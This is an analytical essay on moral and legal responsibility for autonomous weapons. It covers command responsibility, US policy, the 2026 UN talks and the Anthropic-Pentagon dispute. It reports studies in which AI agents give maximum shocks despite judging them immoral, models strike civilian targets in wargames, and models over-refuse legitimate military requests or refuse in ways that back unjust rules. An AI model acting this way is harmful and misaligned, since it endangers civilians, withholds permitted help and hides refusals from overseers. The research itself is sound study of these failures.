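Command responsibility seems the natural basis for blaming the commander. Its modern form comes from the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed in 1946 over atrocities his troops committed in the Philippines. Schieman stresses in *The Soldier's Share* that this precedent holds a commander responsible for what he should have known as well as what he knew. Additional Protocol I covers superiors who had information that should have led them to conclude that a subordinate was committing a breach, and who did not take all feasible measures to stop it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute adds a duty to refer the case to the authorities for investigation.

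The doctrine of command responsibility assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime. If a pilot deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, she commits a crime, and her commander is liable for failing to prevent or punish it. If an AI-controlled drone bombs them, the drone has no criminal intent, so there may be no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Referring the drone to a prosecutor would achieve nothing. A court could read "crime" loosely enough to cover the drone's act, but criminal courts are supposed to avoid stretching offences to fit new cases.

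The problem is limited to cases where a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no human intended it or knowingly ran the risk. A machine's innocent mistakes create no special gap, because a human pilot who honestly and reasonably mistakes a school bus for an army lorry commits no war crime either.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn. In outline, his argument runs as follows:

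1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it works and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that keeps learning can change its own behaviour in ways that neither its makers nor its operators can predict.
3. They therefore lack enough control over some of what it does.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for those acts.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007 and drew a conclusion about their use. His premises are roughly these:

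1. It is permissible to fight a war only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the machine's limits, since it makes choices that they did not put into it.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the more autonomous the machine is, the less his orders determine which targets it attacks.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it in any real sense.
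5. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

Sparrow's machine has to be independent enough that its commander isn't responsible for what it does, but not so independent that it is responsible itself. Both conditions can hold at once. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make choices that their officers can't fully control but who aren't fully to blame for those choices. But few people would accept the children's unpredictability as an excuse for the officer who sent them into battle, since it is a large part of why sending them is wrong.

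Kneer and Christen's participants didn't see a gap, but that can't refute Sparrow, who asks whom it would be *just* to blame.

### The commander's choice to deploy

The most common reply to Sparrow is that a commander can share the blame for what an independent agent does. Schieman observes that if an agent's independence shielded everyone else from blame, as Sparrow thinks, officers would never share the blame for what soldiers do. Soldiers fight for a political community's ends, and commanders decide who fights, where and with what.

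Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American private in Iraq who, with other soldiers, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Green had needed a waiver to enlist because of his criminal record. He had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and on a mental health form he had listed killing them as his only interest. Schieman blames Green fully, but also blames the officers who kept him on duty. He argues that their negligence would have been a moral failing even if Green had never killed anyone.

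The argument applies to machines because the officers' fault lay in arming someone they should have known was unfit. Commanders can be at fault in the same way for arming an unfit drone, whether or not the drone can commit a crime. But this is a moral argument, and it doesn't solve the problem in the legal doctrine. Schieman concedes that the US military's criminal code has no specific provision for prosecuting commanders on this basis.

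He also notes that people seem to consider Curtis LeMay, the general who directed the American firebombing of Japanese cities, far more culpable than the crews who dropped the bombs. But LeMay chose the targets and gave the orders, so he would be directly responsible even if robots had flown the aircraft. The hard case is a commander who gave a lawful order, such as the general in Kneer and Christen's story who sent an AI to bomb a factory.

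For that commander, the question is what he could foresee. He may be unable to predict any single mistake and still know fairly well how often the machine makes them. Suppose that a drone wrongly attacks civilians in 1 percent of its engagements, and that each engagement is independent of the others. The chance of at least one wrongful attack in *n* engagements is

$$1-(1-0.01)^n$$

This comes to about 63 percent for 100 engagements. A commander who sends the drone out a hundred times can't claim that a wrongful killing was unforeseeable, even though he couldn't have predicted when it would happen or who the victim would be.

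Under Schieman's rule for such cases, a commander must restrict a limited weapon to settings where it can be expected to behave acceptably. He takes the rule from Captor, an American sea mine of the 1970s that listened for submarines and launched a torpedo at them. The US Navy claimed that Captor could distinguish Soviet attack submarines from other vessels. Even if it could, officers had to decide when and where to lay the mines, because in peacetime they had no reason to sink a vessel just for being a Soviet submarine. The Aegis system on American warships can shoot down incoming threats without human approval, but US policy generally reserves that mode for last-ditch defence at close range, where an incoming missile looks quite different from an airliner and a human would be too slow.

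This reply works well for reckless and careless commanders, but less well for one who tested the machine, limited its area and had good reason to trust it. If the machine then kills surrendering soldiers, blaming him seems unfair. Schieman accepts this and writes, "so much the worse for fairness", arguing that command has always been a heavy burden. But Sparrow asked who could *justly* be held responsible, so giving up on fairness doesn't answer his question. It would be better to say that a careful commander is not to blame and that the killing was a terrible accident, as when a well-maintained missile veers off course. Sparrow would object that the machine, unlike the missile, selected its victims. That difference matters morally only if the machine's selection was more than a complicated malfunction.

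### Other ways to close the gap

Another proposal is to settle responsibility beforehand. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have argued that a sufficiently senior person could formally agree to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, including acts that the person couldn't foresee. Victims' families would then know whom to hold to account, and a general asked to accept this responsibility would presumably want to see the weapon's test results first.

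Agreeing to answer for something does not make a person guilty of it. A parent who promises to pay for any window a child breaks will owe the money, but the parent did not break the window. Signing in advance can create a duty to compensate, resign or even accept punishment. But if blame depends on what a person did and knew, a signature cannot create it, and punishing the signatory begins to look like punishing a scapegoat who consented.

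Responsibility might also belong to a group. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, one engineer may have labelled the training images, another may have set the threshold for recognising a propane tank, and an officer chose to aim at a petrol station in a city. Each may have done little wrong while the organisation did something appalling. Philosophers who believe in group agency hold that an organisation with its own procedures for forming plans can bear blame beyond that of its members. Ordinary practice partly reflects this view, since courts fine companies and states pay reparations. But each person's share of the blame may become too small to worry them, and taxpayers pay for a fine on a defence ministry.

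In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, using the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew thought the plane was a fighter diving towards them, although the ship's own data showed it climbing. People made the decision at every stage. The United States later agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting liability, and punished nobody. If this counts as a responsibility gap, armies had such gaps long before machines could choose targets.

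Schieman combines the appeal to the commander's choice with a simpler idea, that the machine is a tool. Tools can cause harm but deserve neither praise nor blame, so the people who use them are responsible. He applies this even to a machine that behaves intelligently but has no moral understanding. The tool idea fits the recognition software used in Ukraine very well.

He is less comfortable with more sophisticated systems, which he compares to teenagers. The law gives teenagers more freedom than children and less than adults, and he thinks people should be similarly cautious about what they let a machine decide. This is sensible advice to commanders. But teenagers aren't tools, and people do blame them, though less than they blame adults. If the comparison is a good one, a machine that is enough like a teenager should bear some blame too, which Schieman denies.

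### Could a machine be to blame?

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial agent can be a source of good or evil without having a mind. They require only that it interact with its surroundings, change its state without outside prompting and be able to adapt its own rules. They say people can hold such an agent accountable by correcting, disconnecting or deleting it, but they reserve responsibility for agents with intentions and similar mental states. So although they defend machine moral agency, they don't claim that such a machine deserves blame in the way a pilot might.

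On a stronger view, a machine deserves blame once it can recognise moral reasons and act on them. Suppose an AI in the strike dilemma understood what a child's death means, could explain why it fired, and would have held fire if given a better reason. Someone who thinks blame is a response to how an agent handles reasons would have little ground for excusing it. But if blame also requires a capacity to feel guilt or suffer punishment, as Sparrow suggests, the AI is exempt however well it reasons. Nobody knows how to test a machine for those capacities, so the disagreement is unlikely to end soon.

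Requiring moral feeling for blame would also excuse some people. Doctors diagnosed Green with an antisocial personality disorder, and Schieman says that he was in a real sense blind to obvious features of the moral world. Schieman compares this blindness to that of a capable but morally obtuse weapon, yet he blames Green completely and the weapon not at all. He could defend the difference by saying that Green understood that murder was forbidden, hid his face and staged the scene to look like sectarian violence. But that defense would base blame on understanding the rules, and a machine may come to understand rules before it feels anything.

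Schieman sets the question aside because he thinks real machine moral agents are much further off than capable weapons that lack moral understanding. He adds that anyone who built one would first have to ask whether it has rights. This is a fair objection to using such machines as weapons, since an army can hardly treat a machine as expendable if it can deserve punishment for killing.

### Whether a machine can disobey

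It may seem odd to say that a machine refuses an order if it can't be to blame. Thomas Arnold, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz (Scheutz also worked on the strike studies) give a useful condition for saying so in the title of their paper, *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*. A missile that flies to its coordinates does what its operator wanted, but it doesn't obey her any more than a falling stone obeys the person who dropped it. It therefore doesn't disobey her if it misses.

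An agent obeys an order only if it acts at least partly because someone with authority told it to. It must therefore register that it has been given an order, and its behaviour must depend on who gave the order. To disobey, it must register the order and still not carry it out, for a reason of its own or one its designers gave it. The drones in Zaporizhzhia, which look for propane tanks, don't meet this condition. Neither does a gun's safety catch, even though it prevents shots that a commander wants.

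An agent can meet this condition without being blameworthy. A trained dog or a three-year-old can obey or disobey, though neither deserves much moral blame. A machine could meet the condition in the same limited way if it represents commands, checks who has the authority to give them and declines some of them. It could then refuse an order in the sense that matters to a commander, who needs to know that it understood her and won't fire. An army can build such a machine without settling whether it deserves credit for refusing.

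The law would treat a drone's refusal as the behavior of equipment, and a court martial can't charge a drone with disobedience. If the drone cancels an approved strike on bombers who then kill forty people, investigators would ask who set the conditions under which it cancels, whether the commanders knew of them and whether another crew could have taken over. A human pilot who refuses puts her own decision between her commanders and the missile, but a drone that refuses is carrying out an earlier decision by its designers and the officials who accepted it. Those people should therefore expect to answer for the refusal.

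### American policy

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapon designs to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the kind of target may satisfy it without ever seeing the person the weapon hits.

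Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as supervised weapons that protect ships and bases from sudden attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive places the legal duties on the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons, who must use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

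American policy includes one technical requirement that comes close to refusal. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further instructions from an operator. The policy doesn't require a weapon to stop because what its commander intended is wrong.

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy memo urging faster adoption. It directs the department to use AI models without usage restrictions that would limit lawful military applications, and to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic came into public dispute over such restrictions. The memo also provides for a board that can waive internal requirements not imposed by statute.

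The memo does not repeal the directive, and its effect on the directive is disputed. The narrow reading is that it only stops suppliers from adding their own restrictions and leaves the department's rules on human judgment unchanged. The broader reading is that it puts those rules at risk, because the directive is an internal policy that officials can waive or rewrite. The narrow reading fits the contract language better, but no statute guarantees the phrase about human judgment, as the broader reading assumes.

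A supplier might want its model to decline any strike that would probably kill a child. The memo's opposition to limits on lawful use would cover this restriction, since the law of war permits some of those strikes. A model that declined only unlawful strikes would be compatible with the memo's wording, but someone would have to trust it to judge proportionality.

### The UN talks

The review conference in Geneva in November 2026 left the international rules equally unsettled. In 2023, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes the resulting "rolling text", which the Dutch chair first presented in 2024 and revised from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries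 called this text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 had done so.

Political support was broader still. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October 2026. By then, Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was about to chair one of the conference's main committees, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries had wanted twenty-five days and a draft in 2027.

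The conference accepted the two years but not the negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The final text tells states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes the conference's president, Julien Thöni, as expecting the talks to clarify which weapons existing law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

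People close to the talks disagree about how much the wording matters. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while campaigners quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) called the mandate "watered-down". The campaigners have the stronger case, because the new mandate keeps the rule of consensus, so the same states that rejected the word "negotiate" can reject whatever the experts produce.

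The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict all others, according to Anews. The proposed ban on targeting people would cover a drone that hunts for terrorists by itself. The machine in the strike dilemma is harder to classify because its commanders have already chosen the compound and it decides only whether to fire. If a treaty defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects its own targets, it might not cover a machine that can only accept or refuse a target chosen by a human.

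## How current AI models respond to harmful orders

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are probably the closest existing thing to a machine that can accept or refuse a target. They are programs trained on enormous amounts of text that can respond to instructions in words. No public evidence shows one of them deciding whether to launch a missile, but armies are starting to use them for planning, where a model can refuse to draft a strike plan. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American defence contracts for systems that draft plans and suggest courses of action.

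A model may obey a harmful order, refuse it, refuse a legitimate request, or say that an act is wrong and then do it anyway. Most tests measure only one or two of these four behaviours. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of harmful orders, even though it would be useless to an army.

### Electric shocks on instruction

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a stranger. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that, and 65 percent of them continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

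Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa and his colleagues repeated Milgram's obedience experiment with AI agents, which are models set up to take actions as well as answer questions. He described the results in the CTech interview *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. The researchers used two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. They told each agent that it was the teacher in a memory experiment and that a real student was in the next room. The agents raised the shock to 450 volts in 79 percent of 80 runs, although they knew this could kill the student.

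The 79 percent rate is higher than Milgram's 65 percent, but his figure comes from a version of the experiment with only 40 volunteers, so the difference could be chance. The 79 percent also combines four models, and the interview gives no separate figures. If each model had 20 runs, the total would be about the same whether all four usually obeyed or three always obeyed and one nearly always refused.

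The bigger problem is that when an agent declined because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human. Most people in Milgram's experiment obeyed, and psychology textbooks commonly describe the experiment, so a model that accurately plays an ordinary person in it will obey too. The 79 percent figure may therefore partly reflect models imitating human participants.

Afterwards the agents rated the morality of their actions, and consistently rated higher voltages as less moral. Ben-Zion concludes that they understood the act was wrong and did it anyway. The ratings support a somewhat weaker conclusion, because someone can think 450 volts is worse than 300 without thinking either is wrong under the circumstances. A yes-or-no judgment about whether the act was wrong, like the one Malle and colleagues asked for in the strike dilemma, would have been better evidence.

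*Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) describes a much larger version with eleven open models, which anyone can download. The model had twelve shock buttons and had to begin each reply with "PRESSED" or "REFUSE", after which it could add comments. If it refused, a scripted experimenter insisted, up to five times in all. The researchers ran each model 30 times in each of eight conditions, for a total of 2,640 runs.

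The published counts add up to 800 runs, or 30 percent, that reached the last button, although the paper's title suggests that maximum shocks were the usual result. The models differed widely, with three accounting for 615 of those 800 runs. In half of all runs, the software kept a model's earlier comments in the conversation. In the other half, it deleted them and kept only the record of presses and refusals.

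| Model | Final shocks, comments kept (of 120 runs) | Final shocks, comments deleted (of 120 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2 24B | 113 | 117 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 83 | 119 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 84 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8 | 66 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28 | 33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2 | 5 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 1 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

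Kimi K2.5 never gave the final shock, but on average it didn't stop until around the sixth or seventh button. MiniMax M2.5 usually stopped within the first three.

DeepSeek V3 almost never reached the final shock when it could read its own earlier comments, but did so more than half the time when it couldn't. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that models tend to continue whatever pattern they see, so a model that sees "PRESSED" eight times in a row is likely to press again, while one that sees its own worried remarks is more likely to act in line with them. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits another result. In some conditions the software pressed every second button itself and recorded this as the model's own choice. Those runs reached the final shock 35 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for other runs. Threatening to shut the model down made almost no difference (31 percent against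 30).

Many models also expressed distress but pressed the button anyway. This was the closest behavior in the experiment to judging an act wrong and still doing it, and it suggests that a model's stated objections do not reliably predict its actions.

When models refused, they often ignored the required format and wrote an objection instead. The software discarded these replies as invalid and asked again, and sometimes the second answer was "PRESSED". This finding may matter most for weapons. A fire-control program that accepts only "fire" or "hold", and repeats the question until it gets one of them, could turn a refusal into a strike in the same way, and nobody in the command structure would know about the refusal.

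Status also seems to affect how models respond. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that models complied more often with another model's improper requests when they had the lower-status role. Some of the requests were mild, such as one for a dirty joke, so this is only weak evidence about lethal orders. Still, people who place machines outside the military hierarchy may be wrong about how machines behave in a hierarchy.

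The fame of the original experiments complicates all such tests. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports 41,904 trials on seven classic psychological paradigms and finds no single pattern in the results. Some effects appeared only when the researchers named the experiment, and one appeared only if the model agreed to take part. A one-sentence persona description could erase or reverse an effect. A percentage from a Milgram-style test therefore describes a model's behavior under a particular prompt, and it would be unwise to treat it as a stable trait like a person's temperament.

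### Choosing targets without an order

Drinkall's benchmark compares what models do when no one tells them what to attack. He ran 30 simulations each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in a fictional crisis that began with a surprise invasion. On each of fourteen days, every country could take up to three actions from a list of thirty. Fifteen of the listed actions were strikes, including five on plainly civilian targets such as a hospital, and the rest ranged from waiting to peace talks.

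| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Strikes on dual-use sites per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Dual-use sites, such as ports and power stations, serve both soldiers and civilians. Unlike deliberately bombing a hospital full of patients, attacking a dual-use site can be lawful, depending on how the site is used and whether the attack is proportionate.

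Six countries each taking three actions a day for fourteen days make at most 252 choices per simulation, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target less than 2 percent of the time. That is rare, but a human planner who proposed bombing a refugee camp once in every hundred suggestions would soon be removed. The increase over time is more worrying. Civilian strikes occurred on only 2.5 percent of simulated days during the first four days, but on 25 percent during the last five (47 percent for LLaMA-3.1), so a short test would have missed most of them.

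Drinkall concedes that filling half the list with strikes may have encouraged aggression. He also had no human players for comparison. Perhaps officers playing the same game would also have become more brutal by the second week.

These results don't measure obedience, because the models played the decision-makers and nobody ordered them to bomb anything. The models also couldn't easily refuse, because their instructions allowed only a list of actions in a fixed format. A model that objected could only choose to wait or negotiate.

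Drinkall contrasts his approach with a 2025 study by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models unlawful targeting orders and counted how often they refused. He thinks refusing explicit violations is useful but not enough, and his results support this view. A planning system could refuse an order to bomb a hospital during a test and later put a hospital on its own target list.

### Refusing legitimate military requests

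Armies that use language models complain that the models refuse too many requests. For example, a soldier who has to defend a base against terrorists may need to know how terrorists attack bases, but a model trained for the general public may decline to explain.

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) measured how often 31 public models refused to answer 221 questions written by US Army veterans, one of whom was a special forces soldier for 20 years. GPT-5.2 refused 95 percent of the questions, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4 each refused 45 percent, and DeepSeek R1 refused 26 percent. Reasoning before answering did not necessarily make a model more discerning. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 42 percent without reasoning and 83 percent with it.

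The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a model would refuse in routine headquarters work. FitzGerald and his co-authors work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models refuse too much.

A second benchmark shows how much refusal rates depend on the questions. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) has 519 questions based on the law of war and rules of engagement, and no model refused more than 1.7 percent of them. GPT-5 Mini answered 94 percent correctly, but it refused 95 percent in the veterans' test. Presumably it will explain the rules about detainees but not how to blow up a bridge. *ARMOR 2025* also reports that the few refusals tended to come in high-consequence cases, such as questions about whom a soldier is authorised to engage, when an answer might be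 needed most urgently.

*WARBENCH* (2026) tests more recent models on 136 combat scenarios and records both refusals and violations of the law of war. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 percent of the scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 8.1 percent, and the open model Qwen3.5 2.9 percent.

The closed models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although these were just as violent and raised equally hard humanitarian questions. Because the refusals followed geography instead of concentrating on attacks that the law forbids, they probably don't reflect moral or legal judgment. The most likely reason is that companies filter a politically sensitive topic. Every model that *WARBENCH* tested sometimes broke the law of war when it did answer. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the violations and attacks on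 protected sites 27 percent.

An army therefore can't treat a model's refusals as legal warnings. If planning software refuses to help with a strike in Gaza but helps with an identical strike in Ukraine, the difference reflects its maker's worries about publicity, and the commander can't use it to judge whether either strike is legal.

### Upholding unjust rules

Refusal can also work in favour of authority. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied requests for help in breaking a rule. In most of their 1,290 cases, the rule did not deserve obedience because an illegitimate authority had imposed it, it was unjust or absurd, someone had applied it unfairly, or the person had a good reason for an exception. One case involved a journalist under authoritarian censorship. The control cases had fair rules, which a model should help to uphold.

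The study covered 18 configurations of models from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. The models declined to help in 75.4 percent of the cases with a defective rule. They distinguished somewhat between defective and good rules, since they helped in the other 24.6 percent of these cases but in 4.2 percent of the cases with a good rule.

Some of these refusals had nothing to do with respect for rules, because more than half the requests needed information that could be dangerous in itself. But models declined 59.6 percent of the remaining requests. Refusing less would not be enough to solve the problem, because the model that helped most against bad rules, Grok 4, did so 58 percent of the time but also helped people evade a third of the good ones.

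The models considered whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5 percent of the bad-rule cases, and mostly declined to help anyway. Pattison and colleagues see a gap between recognising a problem and acting on it. The agents that rated a shock as immoral after giving it showed a similar gap. But the 57.5 percent counts any response that treated the rule's legitimacy as open, even if the model then decided that the rule was fine. The true figure is probably lower, because another language model did the counting and human checkers found that it labelled responses as engaging with the question too readily.

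Refusal is also a broad category. It included responses that many people would call sensible advice, such as telling a tenant to consult a lawyer without explaining how to get around the landlord's rule.

Only 47 of the cases concern a military command, so the totals mostly reflect landlords, employers, schools and governments. But they suggest that a machine that refuses instructions may not always protect people from bad orders. If a soldier believes an order is unlawful and asks a model how to avoid carrying it out, the model's refusal to help supports the commander. Whether a refusal is morally good depends on which instruction the machine refuses, and the models in these tests are not very good at telling which ones to refuse.

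### From text to a weapon

These results apply at most to a future weapon controlled by a language model, not to the drones used in Ukraine, which can't recognize an order at all. Even for such a weapon, a text test leaves out a great deal. The model gets a clear description of the target, whereas a real sensor might show a blurred shape that could be a child. The test also includes no jamming and no deadline of a few seconds, and it doesn't show whether the rest of the weapon would stop if the model refused.

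The gap between simulation and real use is much smaller for planning software. A model that helps a headquarters choose targets receives largely text in both settings and may have no way to distinguish them. The usual excuse for bad results in simulations, that the model recognized the scenario as a game, is therefore less reassuring. A model that bombs hospitals because it treats the war as fictional might treat a real war the same way.

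The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that AI agents used in targeting take over initiative and interpretation from people. An agent can decide to send another drone for a closer look, or decide that a case is clear enough to proceed without consulting a human. Even if programmers write an explicit rule for when the agent must ask, the language model has to interpret that rule. A test that only asks a model to accept or refuse a finished order does not measure these earlier decisions.

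The tests can show that certain failures happen and what makes them more likely. DeepSeek V3's results are good evidence that deleting a model's comments can make it more obedient, and a weapons designer would be foolish to ignore that. But the results are not evidence that a drone would obey an unlawful order 55 percent of the time.

The results also go out of date quickly. Drinkall's three models are several generations old, and even GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are no longer their makers' top models. A newer model may be better or worse in these respects, even if it is more capable overall. The most capable models in the veterans' test were spread across the whole range of refusal rates.

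### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can refuse to supply a model for certain uses before the model ever receives an order. The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude, fought publicly over this in February 2026.

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. According to Drinkall, Claude has run on a classified government cloud since November 2024, and the company won a Pentagon contract for AI agents in July 2025. But Anthropic insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of people in the United States or to power fully autonomous weapons. In January, a memo from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called for contracts that allowed "any lawful use". In late February he gave the company until the 27th to drop both limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th.

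Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly practical. He accepted that they might one day be important for national defence, but said that today's models were not reliable enough and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. On surveillance, he argued that the law did not yet account for AI's ability to assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

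The Pentagon replied that it did not want to spy on Americans illegally or use weapons without human involvement, and that this was irrelevant. Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and its commanders are responsible for obeying the law. A supplier that adds its own conditions gains a veto over operations although nobody elected it, and a commander can't stop during a crisis to negotiate with a software company.

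Both arguments have some force. The Pentagon is right that a democracy shouldn't let contractors run its wars, but a company that declines to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe isn't running a war. The Pentagon can buy from someone else. Its case is strongest where switching suppliers is difficult, because few companies make models this good and replacing one inside classified systems takes months.

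On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The label is meant to protect military systems from suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage or spying, and the government had never publicly applied it to an American company. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors as well as its own contracts.

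OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same night. The agreement allows all lawful uses, but OpenAI said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI kept control of its own safety software and said its models would run only in the cloud, not on the weapons. After criticism, it added more explicit wording on surveillance. The agreement differs from Anthropic's position mainly in who can change the limits. If the restriction on weapons depends on the Pentagon's own policy on human judgment, the Pentagon can loosen it by rewriting the policy.

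Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation and the president's instruction, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking out. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation based on a different procurement law and scheduled arguments for May. Neither ruling was final, but together they left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts and able to work for other agencies.

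If read narrowly, Anthropic's limit on weapons would probably not cover the AI in the strike dilemma, because the commanders have already chosen the target. A treaty might not cover it for the same reason.

### What developers tell their models

A supplier's limits on how its models are used can be entirely independent of how often those models refuse requests. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced versions of Claude for national security customers and advertised that they refused less when handling classified material, while it withheld its models from certain uses altogether. A supplier could also sign a contract with no restrictions and deliver a model that refuses many of soldiers' requests.

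A supply limit applies before anyone gives an order and covers a whole category of uses, including lawful strikes, while a model's refusal applies only to a single instruction. The refusal also lasts only as long as whoever controls the model wants it to. FitzGerald and colleagues showed that a model's owner can remove most of its refusals after training, with only a small loss of skill at other military tasks.

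OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its published rules for its models, ranks instructions in a "chain of command", a term borrowed from the military. The company's own rules come first, followed by instructions from businesses that build on its models, and then the user's. The highest-ranking rules say that people should never use the models to facilitate war crimes, genocide or torture. On paper, these rules therefore override a general's order to help with any of these crimes.

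Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should refuse requests to help seize power illegitimately, even from Anthropic, "just as a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". The reasoning is that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might have refused. The constitution also lets Claude act as a conscientious objector, but tells it not to resist legitimate oversight by lying or sabotage. This is very close to what counts as refusal for the pilot.

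One weakness in comparing AI models with soldiers is that copies of one model are likely to respond to the same order in much the same way. A general who gives a criminal order to ten thousand soldiers has to worry that some of them will disobey, whereas ten thousand copies of a model may all refuse or all obey. A soldier can also go to prison for obeying such an order, which gives him a reason to hesitate that no model has.

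An order to fire on peaceful protesters is also an easy case, of the kind courts call manifestly unlawful. In harder cases, Claude is supposed to weigh harms and benefits under the constitution, which has no rule for an approved strike that may kill a child and may save a crowd. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models and allows for specialised models that don't fully fit it, so a commander couldn't rely on it to predict what a military version would refuse.

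## Designs for machines that can refuse an order

An army that wants to know in advance what its machines will refuse can write the grounds for refusal into their software, instead of leaving each case to a general-purpose model. Roboticists have proposed ways to do this since the 2000s. Some of the proposals have worked in simulations or on small laboratory robots, and the rest exist only on paper.

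### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe the best-known design. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes a drone's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the software proposes an attack, the governor runs four checks:

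1. **Identification.** Has the drone identified the target with enough certainty?
2. **Prohibitions.** Would the attack break any coded rule from the law of war or the mission's rules of engagement? A single breach blocks it.
3. **Obligations.** Does a mission rule *require* the attack? If none does, the drone holds fire even though nothing forbids firing.
4. **Proportionality.** The governor searches through weapons and release points for the combination that does the least damage. If even that does too much damage for the importance of the target, it blocks the attack.

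In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a rule protects cultural sites such as cemeteries. In another, the target was a convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor allowed the attack after finding a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

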